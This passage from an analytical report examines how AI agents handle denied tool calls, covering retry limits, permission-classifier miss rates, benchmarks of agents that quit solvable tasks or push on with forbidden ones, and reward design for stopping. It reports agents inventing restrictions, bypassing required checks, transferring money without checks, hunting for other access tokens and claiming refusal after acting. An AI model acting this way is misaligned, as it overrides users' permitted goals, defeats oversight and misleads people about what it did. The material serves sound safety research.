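The table assumes r = 0.5. For unmarked denials, it uses q = 0.3, the share of denials that were conditional in Sankar and colleagues' runs. For denials the harness has marked as conditional, it uses an assumed q = 0.8, set below 1 because this agent may be unable to meet some requirements.

| Further attempt | Unmarked denial | Marked conditional | Marked final |
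|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 15% | 40% | 0% |
| 2nd | 8.8% | 33% | 0% |
| 3rd | 4.8% | 25% | 0% |
| 4th | 2.5% | 17% | 0% |
| 5th | 1.3% | 10% | 0% |
| 6th | 0.7% | 5.6% | 0% |

If an attempt costs $0.11 and a recovery is worth $1.50, the agent should stop when p, the chance that the next attempt succeeds, falls below 0.11 ÷ 1.50 = 7.3%. That allows two more attempts after an unmarked denial, five after a conditional one and none after a final one. The agent only needs to consider the next attempt because p only falls as attempts fail.

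Auto mode and both research systems use the same limit of two further attempts, or three denials in a row. This agreement depends on the assumed numbers, but the limit isn't very sensitive to V. If ending an unattended run meant redoing $30 of work, V would be twenty times larger, but the limit for an unmarked denial would rise only from two further attempts to six.

In this calculation, a call counts as an attempt only if it follows a real change, such as running the missing tests.

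Developers can replace the assumed figures with their own by recording how often the next attempt succeeds after one denial, after two, and so on. With a limit of three attempts, they can't see whether a fourth would have succeeded, so they need some test runs with a much higher limit.

### What a wrong limit costs

Setting the retry limit too high often wastes little money. The ten-call loop priced earlier cost $0.22 with caching, the same as 13 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour. If cost were the only concern, a developer might let the agent try many more times before interrupting anyone.

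The stronger reason for a low limit is that a permission check can miss something. Auto mode's classifier let through 17% of a set of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. If an agent kept proposing different versions of such an action, and the classifier judged each one independently, the chance that one got through before three blocks in a row would be 1 − 0.83³ = 43%. Before ten blocks it would be 84%. Real judgments of similar actions are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The risk still belongs in the rule:

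p × V < c + m × H

If an attempt has a 1% chance (m) of causing the forbidden effect undetected, and the harm (H) would be $500, each attempt carries an expected harm of $5, about 45 times the $0.11 it costs to run. In that case, the harness should hand over to a person after the first denial.

A retry limit that is too low ends runs that would have recovered, as happened with one OSGuard task, and interrupts people more often. Frequent interruptions make people less careful. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

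People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but the gap is a reason to give a person one complete question instead of a series of prompts.

The agent's question to the person should include the action it wanted to take, the rule that stopped it, what it has already tried and what would lift the denial. In Claude Code, a user can open the list of recent denials and mark one for retry, and the harness then tells the model that it may send the call again. A retry option suits a conditional denial. After a final denial, approval would only lead to the same refusal, so the person needs other choices, such as changing the task, doing the step themselves or ending the run.

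## When agents quit or carry on, and what training does to it

A retry limit only stops an agent that keeps retrying. It has no effect on an agent that gives up after one refusal, or on one that accepts the refusal and reports a made-up result. In both cases the run ends because of the model's own behavior, which its training shapes.

### Telling a warranted stop from an unwarranted one

Suppose a proxy blocks a coding agent from downloading a library. If the company's own server has the library, ending the task is an unwarranted stop, because the agent could still have finished. If no permitted source has it and nobody can change the proxy to allow the download, ending the task with an honest report is a warranted stop, and continuing to try outside sites is carrying on with an impossible task.

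| | The agent stops | The agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted solution exists | Unwarranted stop | Correct |
| No permitted solution exists | Warranted stop | Futile, or a breach of the rule |

The two kinds of stop can look identical in the log, down to the closing message. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the task had a permitted solution, which can include asking the user for approval. If a user is present and would approve the action, the task is still solvable after a conditional denial, but in an unattended run the same denial may make stopping the right choice.

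Replaying a known solution successfully under the same policy proves that the task is solvable. A task may still be solvable if the replay fails, as in Boundary-Bench, where 32 tasks whose original solutions failed under the strict policy still had a permitted solution.

Proving that a task is impossible is harder, so Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, start from a solvable task and break it:

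1. They build a simulated environment, with a database and tools that work on it.
2. One model proposes tasks, and a separate model has to complete each one using only the tools. This leaves a working solution on record.
3. Several models independently suggest a change to the environment that would make the task impossible.
4. One review checks that the change makes sense in the setting. Another, the "rescue policy", looks for any other route by which an agent could still finish. A proposal that fails either review goes back for revision.

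This produces a pair of tasks with the same request, one solvable and one not. The rescue check matters for denials because an agent may find a route that the task's author never considered. A language model does the search, though, so the check can miss such a route.

*AgentAbstain* builds its pairs in a similar way, and has a model from a different family look for counterexamples to the claim that the agent should stop. Three people then reviewed 100 of its 263 pairs, and each judged between 94% and 98% of those to be well designed. A few of the mistakes it records may therefore be due to flawed tasks.

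Pairs also prevent an agent from scoring well by habit. Paired accuracy gives credit only when the agent gets both the solvable and the impossible version of a task right, so an agent that always stops scores zero because it gets every solvable version wrong. An agent that stops at random with probability r, whatever the task, has an expected paired accuracy of r(1 − r), which is at most 25%.

### Quitting a task that could still succeed

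Giving an agent a way to ask questions can make it give up sooner. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks with faulty instructions, such as a missing date or a mention of something that doesn't exist. They ran the tasks with and without actions for questioning a simulated user. In one pair of runs, the agent's first search returned "No result found". Without the option to ask, the agent moved on to the other half of the request and succeeded. With the option, it gave up right after the empty result without asking anything. Bao and colleagues suggest that the option lowered the agent's threshold for quitting, so that it treated a recoverable problem as unrecoverable.

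This is a single pair of runs, and an empty result is not a denial. In the wider results, the option to ask raised the success of all seven models on operating-system and database tasks with every kind of fault, but its effect on tasks that used outside web services depended on the model. When the instructions for those tasks were ambiguous, the option lowered Qwen3's success from 75.3% to 31.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 64.3% to 5.3%, but GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 each lost less than two points. Quitting can't explain all of these drops, because in another pair of runs the option led the model to write malformed tool calls.

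Agents can also stop because they believe in a restriction that nobody imposed. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 days of a personal assistant's work in eight worlds. Each world contained 24 problems to notice and resolve, such as an insurer listing a premium as unpaid when the bank has a receipt. Six systems ran through every world three times, with success rates from 23.6% for Grok 4.6 to 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra running in Codex.

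Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the main cause of each of 1,936 failures. In 18.9% of them, the main cause was that the agent had added a condition that wasn't in the task. The share was 29.8% for Qwen and 2.4% for Astra, though Astra's setup differed from the others' and 38.9% of its failures had too little evidence to classify.

One of these failures began on day 19, when the Qwen agent asked for a rent review and received a rejection stating that its evidence did not match the specified procedure. The agent guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to try again once it arrived. On day 24 it reported that it had not retried because there was still no such record, though the rejection had not required one. The agent was able to retry, since in the same run it correctly waited a day for a quota to reset and then tried again, but it had misread what the rent review rejection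 required.

The agents did much better when the reply named the field to correct and its required format. In all 99 such cases with enough time left, they sent an acceptable follow-up, and in 91 they reached the goal. This fits the evidence that a denial message should name the missing requirement.

Another mistake was to read a rule against committing without the user's confirmation as a rule against making inquiries. In the insurance example, the assistant may contact the bank and the insurer but needs the user's confirmation before committing to anything. To test the effect of this mistake, Zhang and colleagues took one saved moment from each of six worlds and gave Qwen3-Max a note that wrongly forbade contact. They ran each version of the note ten times at each moment.

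| Note the agent received | Runs with a permitted inquiry |
|---|---|
| The false ban on contact | 5 of 60 |
| The same ban in other words | 8 of 60 |
| A correction separating inquiries from commitments | 60 of 60 |

In 360 control runs, where the ban on contact was real, the agent never tried to make contact. The researchers wrote the false note themselves, so the experiment shows how strongly such a note influences an agent, not how often agents write one. A harness that summarises a denial should therefore record both what the rule forbids and what remains allowed, such as "may not accept the offer, may ask about it".

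Agents also failed to return to a task once a temporary obstacle had gone. A Gemini agent tried to resolve a conflict between two appointments on day 10, but the contact was unavailable. The contact was back by day 15, a week before the deadline, but the agent never tried again. A reminder to follow up, retry or use another permitted approach restarted the work in one of three continuations, but too late to meet the deadline.

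How often agents quit too early probably depends on the setting. In Boundary-Bench, early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs under the strict policy.

### Carrying on when the agent should stop

*AgentAbstain* tested 17 models in four harnesses on paired versions of tasks. The agent should finish one version, but the other has a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired accuracy, 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%.

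The models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and stopped on 59.1% of those they should have declined. Only Opus 4.7 was better at stopping (79.0%) than at finishing (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash was at the opposite extreme, stopping on 43.6% and finishing 91.7%.

The benchmark covers eight reasons for stopping, and the closest to a denial is the failure of a needed tool during the run. The table gives the share of pairs in which the agent stopped when the tool failed, counting only pairs in which it completed the working version.

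| Model | Stopped after the tool failure |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.0% |

These figures are rough because each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model attempted each task once, but they suggest that many agents notice when a tool plainly doesn't work. Agents had much more trouble stopping when two sources contradicted each other, with an average paired accuracy of 28%. A clear refusal is more like a broken tool than like contradictory sources. But nobody had forbidden what the broken tool was meant to do, so the benchmark doesn't show whether these models would respect a ban.

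Among the tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the run, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's result. Some agents acknowledged the reason and continued. In one case, the agent got around a required check by using a different tool. In others, agents noted that a required check was unavailable and transferred money anyway.

The runs on tasks that called for stopping ended in four ways:

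| What the agent did | What it told the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | That it was refusing, or a question | 59.9% |
| Held back | Nothing that made the refusal clear | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | Presented the result as sound | 19.7% |
| Went ahead | That it had refused | 2.6% |

The last row is the smallest and the most dangerous, because a user who reads only the closing message would believe that nothing had happened. (On tasks that asked only for a report, there was no action to take, so the reply alone decided the label.)

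Being good at tasks did not make a model good at stopping. Within each model, the correlation between completing one half of a pair and stopping on the other averaged −0.10, where 0 means no relationship. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, by 13 and 22 points respectively. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at finishing but worse at stopping.

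HERA's benchmark of 60 pairs covers newer models. GPT-6 Astra in a plain harness got both halves right in 70.0% of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48.3%. These scores can't be compared with *AgentAbstain*'s 59.5% because the tasks are different.

Luo and colleagues then improved Luna's results without changing the model. Over several rounds, an automatic optimiser edited the harness's prompts, memory, tools and control logic in response to failures. Between rounds, the system generated new pairs aimed at the current harness's weaknesses. It adopted a new harness only if the stopping rate or the paired score rose on separate validation tasks and neither fell.

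| GPT-5.6 Luna on 60 new pairs | Plain harness | Revised harness |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped on impossible tasks | 61.7% (37) | 83.3% (50) |
| Completed solvable tasks | 68.3% (41) | 76.7% (46) |
| Got both halves right | 48.3% (29) | 70.0% (42) |

Both rates rose, so the harness did more than make the agent cautious. On 19 other models, the same harness raised the stopping rate by 15.3 points on average and the paired score by 12.5. Luna in the revised harness matched Astra in the plain one at an estimated 85% lower cost. Builders whose agents don't stop when they should can therefore try changing the harness before replacing the model.

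### Giving the agent an explicit option to quit

A simpler change is to tell the agent that it may quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a framework in which a language model simulates the tools. The user's instructions are harmless but leave out something important, and the simulator sets up conditions in which a careless agent is likely to do damage.

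Each model ran with three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention quitting. The simple prompt allowed the agent to quit at any time. The specified prompt also required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

The simple version raised safety by 0.17 on average and left helpfulness almost unchanged (−0.007). The specified version raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Models differed widely in whether they used the option at all:

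| Model | Quit rate, simple → specified | Safety, baseline → specified | Helpfulness, baseline → specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.0% → 72.2% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% → 57.6% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% → 11.8% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.8% → 34.7% | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% → 0.0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

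The average loss of helpfulness was tiny, but commercial and open models differed. The specified version lowered helpfulness by about 0.10 for the six commercial models. For the six open models, helpfulness rose by about 0.04, but five of them quit in fewer than 9% of scenarios, so the option to quit had little chance to reduce their helpfulness.

Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three-quarters of the scenarios and lost hardly any helpfulness, presumably because it had been handling most of them badly, with a baseline score of only about 1 out of 3. Bonagiri and colleagues draw the same conclusion for the models in general. But they chose scenarios in which acting was risky, with no matched safe versions, so we can't tell from the study how often the prompt would make an agent quit a task it could have finished.

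That is a real worry for denials because the specified prompt, read literally, tells an agent to quit whenever it needs more information, while the right response to many conditional denials is to get the information and continue. The study also counted an agent as having quit if it ended by asking for clarification. The standing instruction suggested earlier is meant to prevent unnecessary quitting by having the agent ask questions and try permitted alternatives before it stops.

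### Why reward favours carrying on

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. What the agent learns about quitting depends on how the grader scores attempts in which it quits.

Suppose a correct finish earns a reward of 1 and any other outcome earns 0. If carrying on leads to a correct finish with probability p, its expected reward is p, while stopping earns 0. Carrying on is therefore never worse than stopping, and it is better even if p is only one in a thousand. Repeated attempts can also make success likely. If each of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 0.1, the agent finishes correctly with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

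When a task is impossible, the model earns no reward whether it quits or carries on. Training on such a task gives it no reason to prefer either, so it will probably do what it learned on solvable tasks, which is to keep trying. Search-R1, trained with rewards only for correct answers, almost never declined to answer.

To change this, the trainer can pay s for a warranted stop and deduct w for a wrong finish, such as an invented result. Carrying on now pays 1 with probability p and −w with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is p − (1 − p)w. The agent does better by stopping when

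s > p − (1 − p)w

Solving for p gives the threshold below which stopping pays:

p < (s + w) ÷ (1 + w)

For an agent with a 10% chance of finishing correctly (p = 0.1):

| Payment for stopping, s | Penalty for a wrong finish, w | Value of carrying on | Better choice | Agent stops below p = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | Carry on | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | Stop | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Carry on | 0.09 |
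| 0 | 0.2 | −0.08 | Stop | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.80 | Stop | 0.60 |

If stopping earns no reward, stopping and carrying on have the same expected reward when the penalty for a wrong finish, w, is 1/9, or about 0.11. Even a small penalty is therefore enough to make this agent stop. The rewards in the last row favor stopping too strongly, because an agent that could resolve a conditional denial half the time would still do better by quitting.

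The table assumes that the agent is sure its stop would count as warranted. If the agent instead thinks there is a probability u that no permitted solution exists, its expected reward for stopping is only u × s. Take s = 0.5, w = 0 and p = 0.1. An agent with u = 0.8 expects 0.4 from stopping and should stop, while one with u = 0.1 expects 0.05 and should carry on. The trainer can reward stopping this way only if it knows which training tasks are impossible, as it does with pairs like HERA's.

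The grader also has to detect forbidden routes. If it checks only the final state, an agent that finishes by breaking a rule still earns the full reward of 1. If a forbidden route works 90% of the time and an honest stop scores 0.2, the trainer must deduct more than 0.7 on average for taking that route to make stopping the better choice. If the grader catches only half of the breaches, the penalty for each one it catches must exceed 1.4. Anthropic's incident log describes an agent that searched for other access tokens after an authentication error. A lax grader would encourage that behavior, though the incident alone doesn't show what caused it.

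### Training experiments that pay for stopping

Researchers have trained models with rewards of this shape, mostly to answer questions, where stopping means saying "I don't know". *TruthRL* (2025) compared a two-way reward, which treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, with a three-way reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. The two-way reward quickly drove abstentions almost to zero, while the three-way reward preserved them.

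This follows from the stopping rule. If stopping earns the same reward as a wrong finish, then s = −w, and the threshold (s + w) ÷ (1 + w) is 0 however large the penalty w is. With the three-way reward (s = 0, w = 1), the threshold is 0.5.

A fixed threshold can also make a model abstain too much early in training and never recover, as *KARL* (2026) describes. Early on, the model gets most questions wrong. At p = 0.1, answering is worth −0.8 and abstaining 0, so abstaining is the better choice at that point. The training method compares several of the model's responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others. Once every response is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and the model can't learn anything from them, even on questions it could have learned to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains this failure theoretically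 and notes that several groups had run into it as an engineering obstacle.

Other designs change the payment for stopping or the penalty:

- *TIAR* (2026) replaces the fixed payment with one that depends on difficulty, 1 − 2p, where the trainer estimates p from the model's own attempts. Abstaining pays 1 on a question the model always gets wrong and −1 on one it always gets right. Under the stopping rule the threshold stays at 0.5, but the incentive on either side of it doubles.
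- *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty gives only one balance between accuracy and coverage. A developer who wants a more cautious model has to train another one.
- *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty at 1 and treats the payment for "I don't know" as a setting to tune.
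- *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets the model stop at any point while it is still reasoning, for a fixed payment between 0 and 1 that controls how often it does so. This is the closest of these designs to an agent's position, since an agent can also stop at every step.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a result that the stopping rule doesn't predict. Its training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or for admitting uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. With s = 1 and w = 0 the threshold is 1, so the model should never risk an answer. But it kept the accuracy of the model it started from and abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The training also penalised drifting away from the original model, and answering where it was already confident was the smallest change that earned the reward. The finished model's behaviour therefore depends on its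 starting habits and on how far training lets it move, as well as on the reward.

Including impossible tasks in training may matter as much as the size of the rewards. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement training on maths problems could cut a model's rate of refusing unanswerable ones by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions was straightforward and did not harm its performance on other tasks.

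Training refusal looks easier in these results than in *KARL*, which describes a collapse. This is probably because the trainer knew which problems had no answer and could reward refusal only on those, whereas a three-way reward makes "I don't know" a safe choice on every question.

### Applying this to denied calls

These experiments trained models on questions, not on refused tool calls, so they are not a controlled test of how reward changes an agent's response to a denial. Unlike a model answering a question, an agent can also ask the user, meet a requirement or use another permitted method. A reward based only on finishing or stopping would not account for these choices. If nobody in the training environment answers the agent's questions, asking brings no reward and the agent may learn not to ask.

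A training set for denials would therefore need conditional denials that the agent can resolve alone, conditional denials that depend on a simulated user who sometimes says no, and final denials with and without a permitted alternative. The grader would have to reward the right response to each kind, not only a finished task.

The share of impossible tasks matters if all denials read alike. Suppose every task returns the same bare denial, a share u of the tasks is impossible, a correct finish or a warranted stop gets a reward of 1, and wrong finishes are not penalized. If the agent can finish half of the solvable tasks, carrying on gets an average reward of 0.5 × (1 − u) and stopping gets u, so stopping is better when u is above one third. With 40% impossible tasks, the agent would learn to quit after every bare denial, and with 20% it would learn never to quit. Either habit is wrong for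 the rest of the tasks. To learn when to quit, the agent needs denials that differ according to what it can still do, or a way to find that out before it decides.
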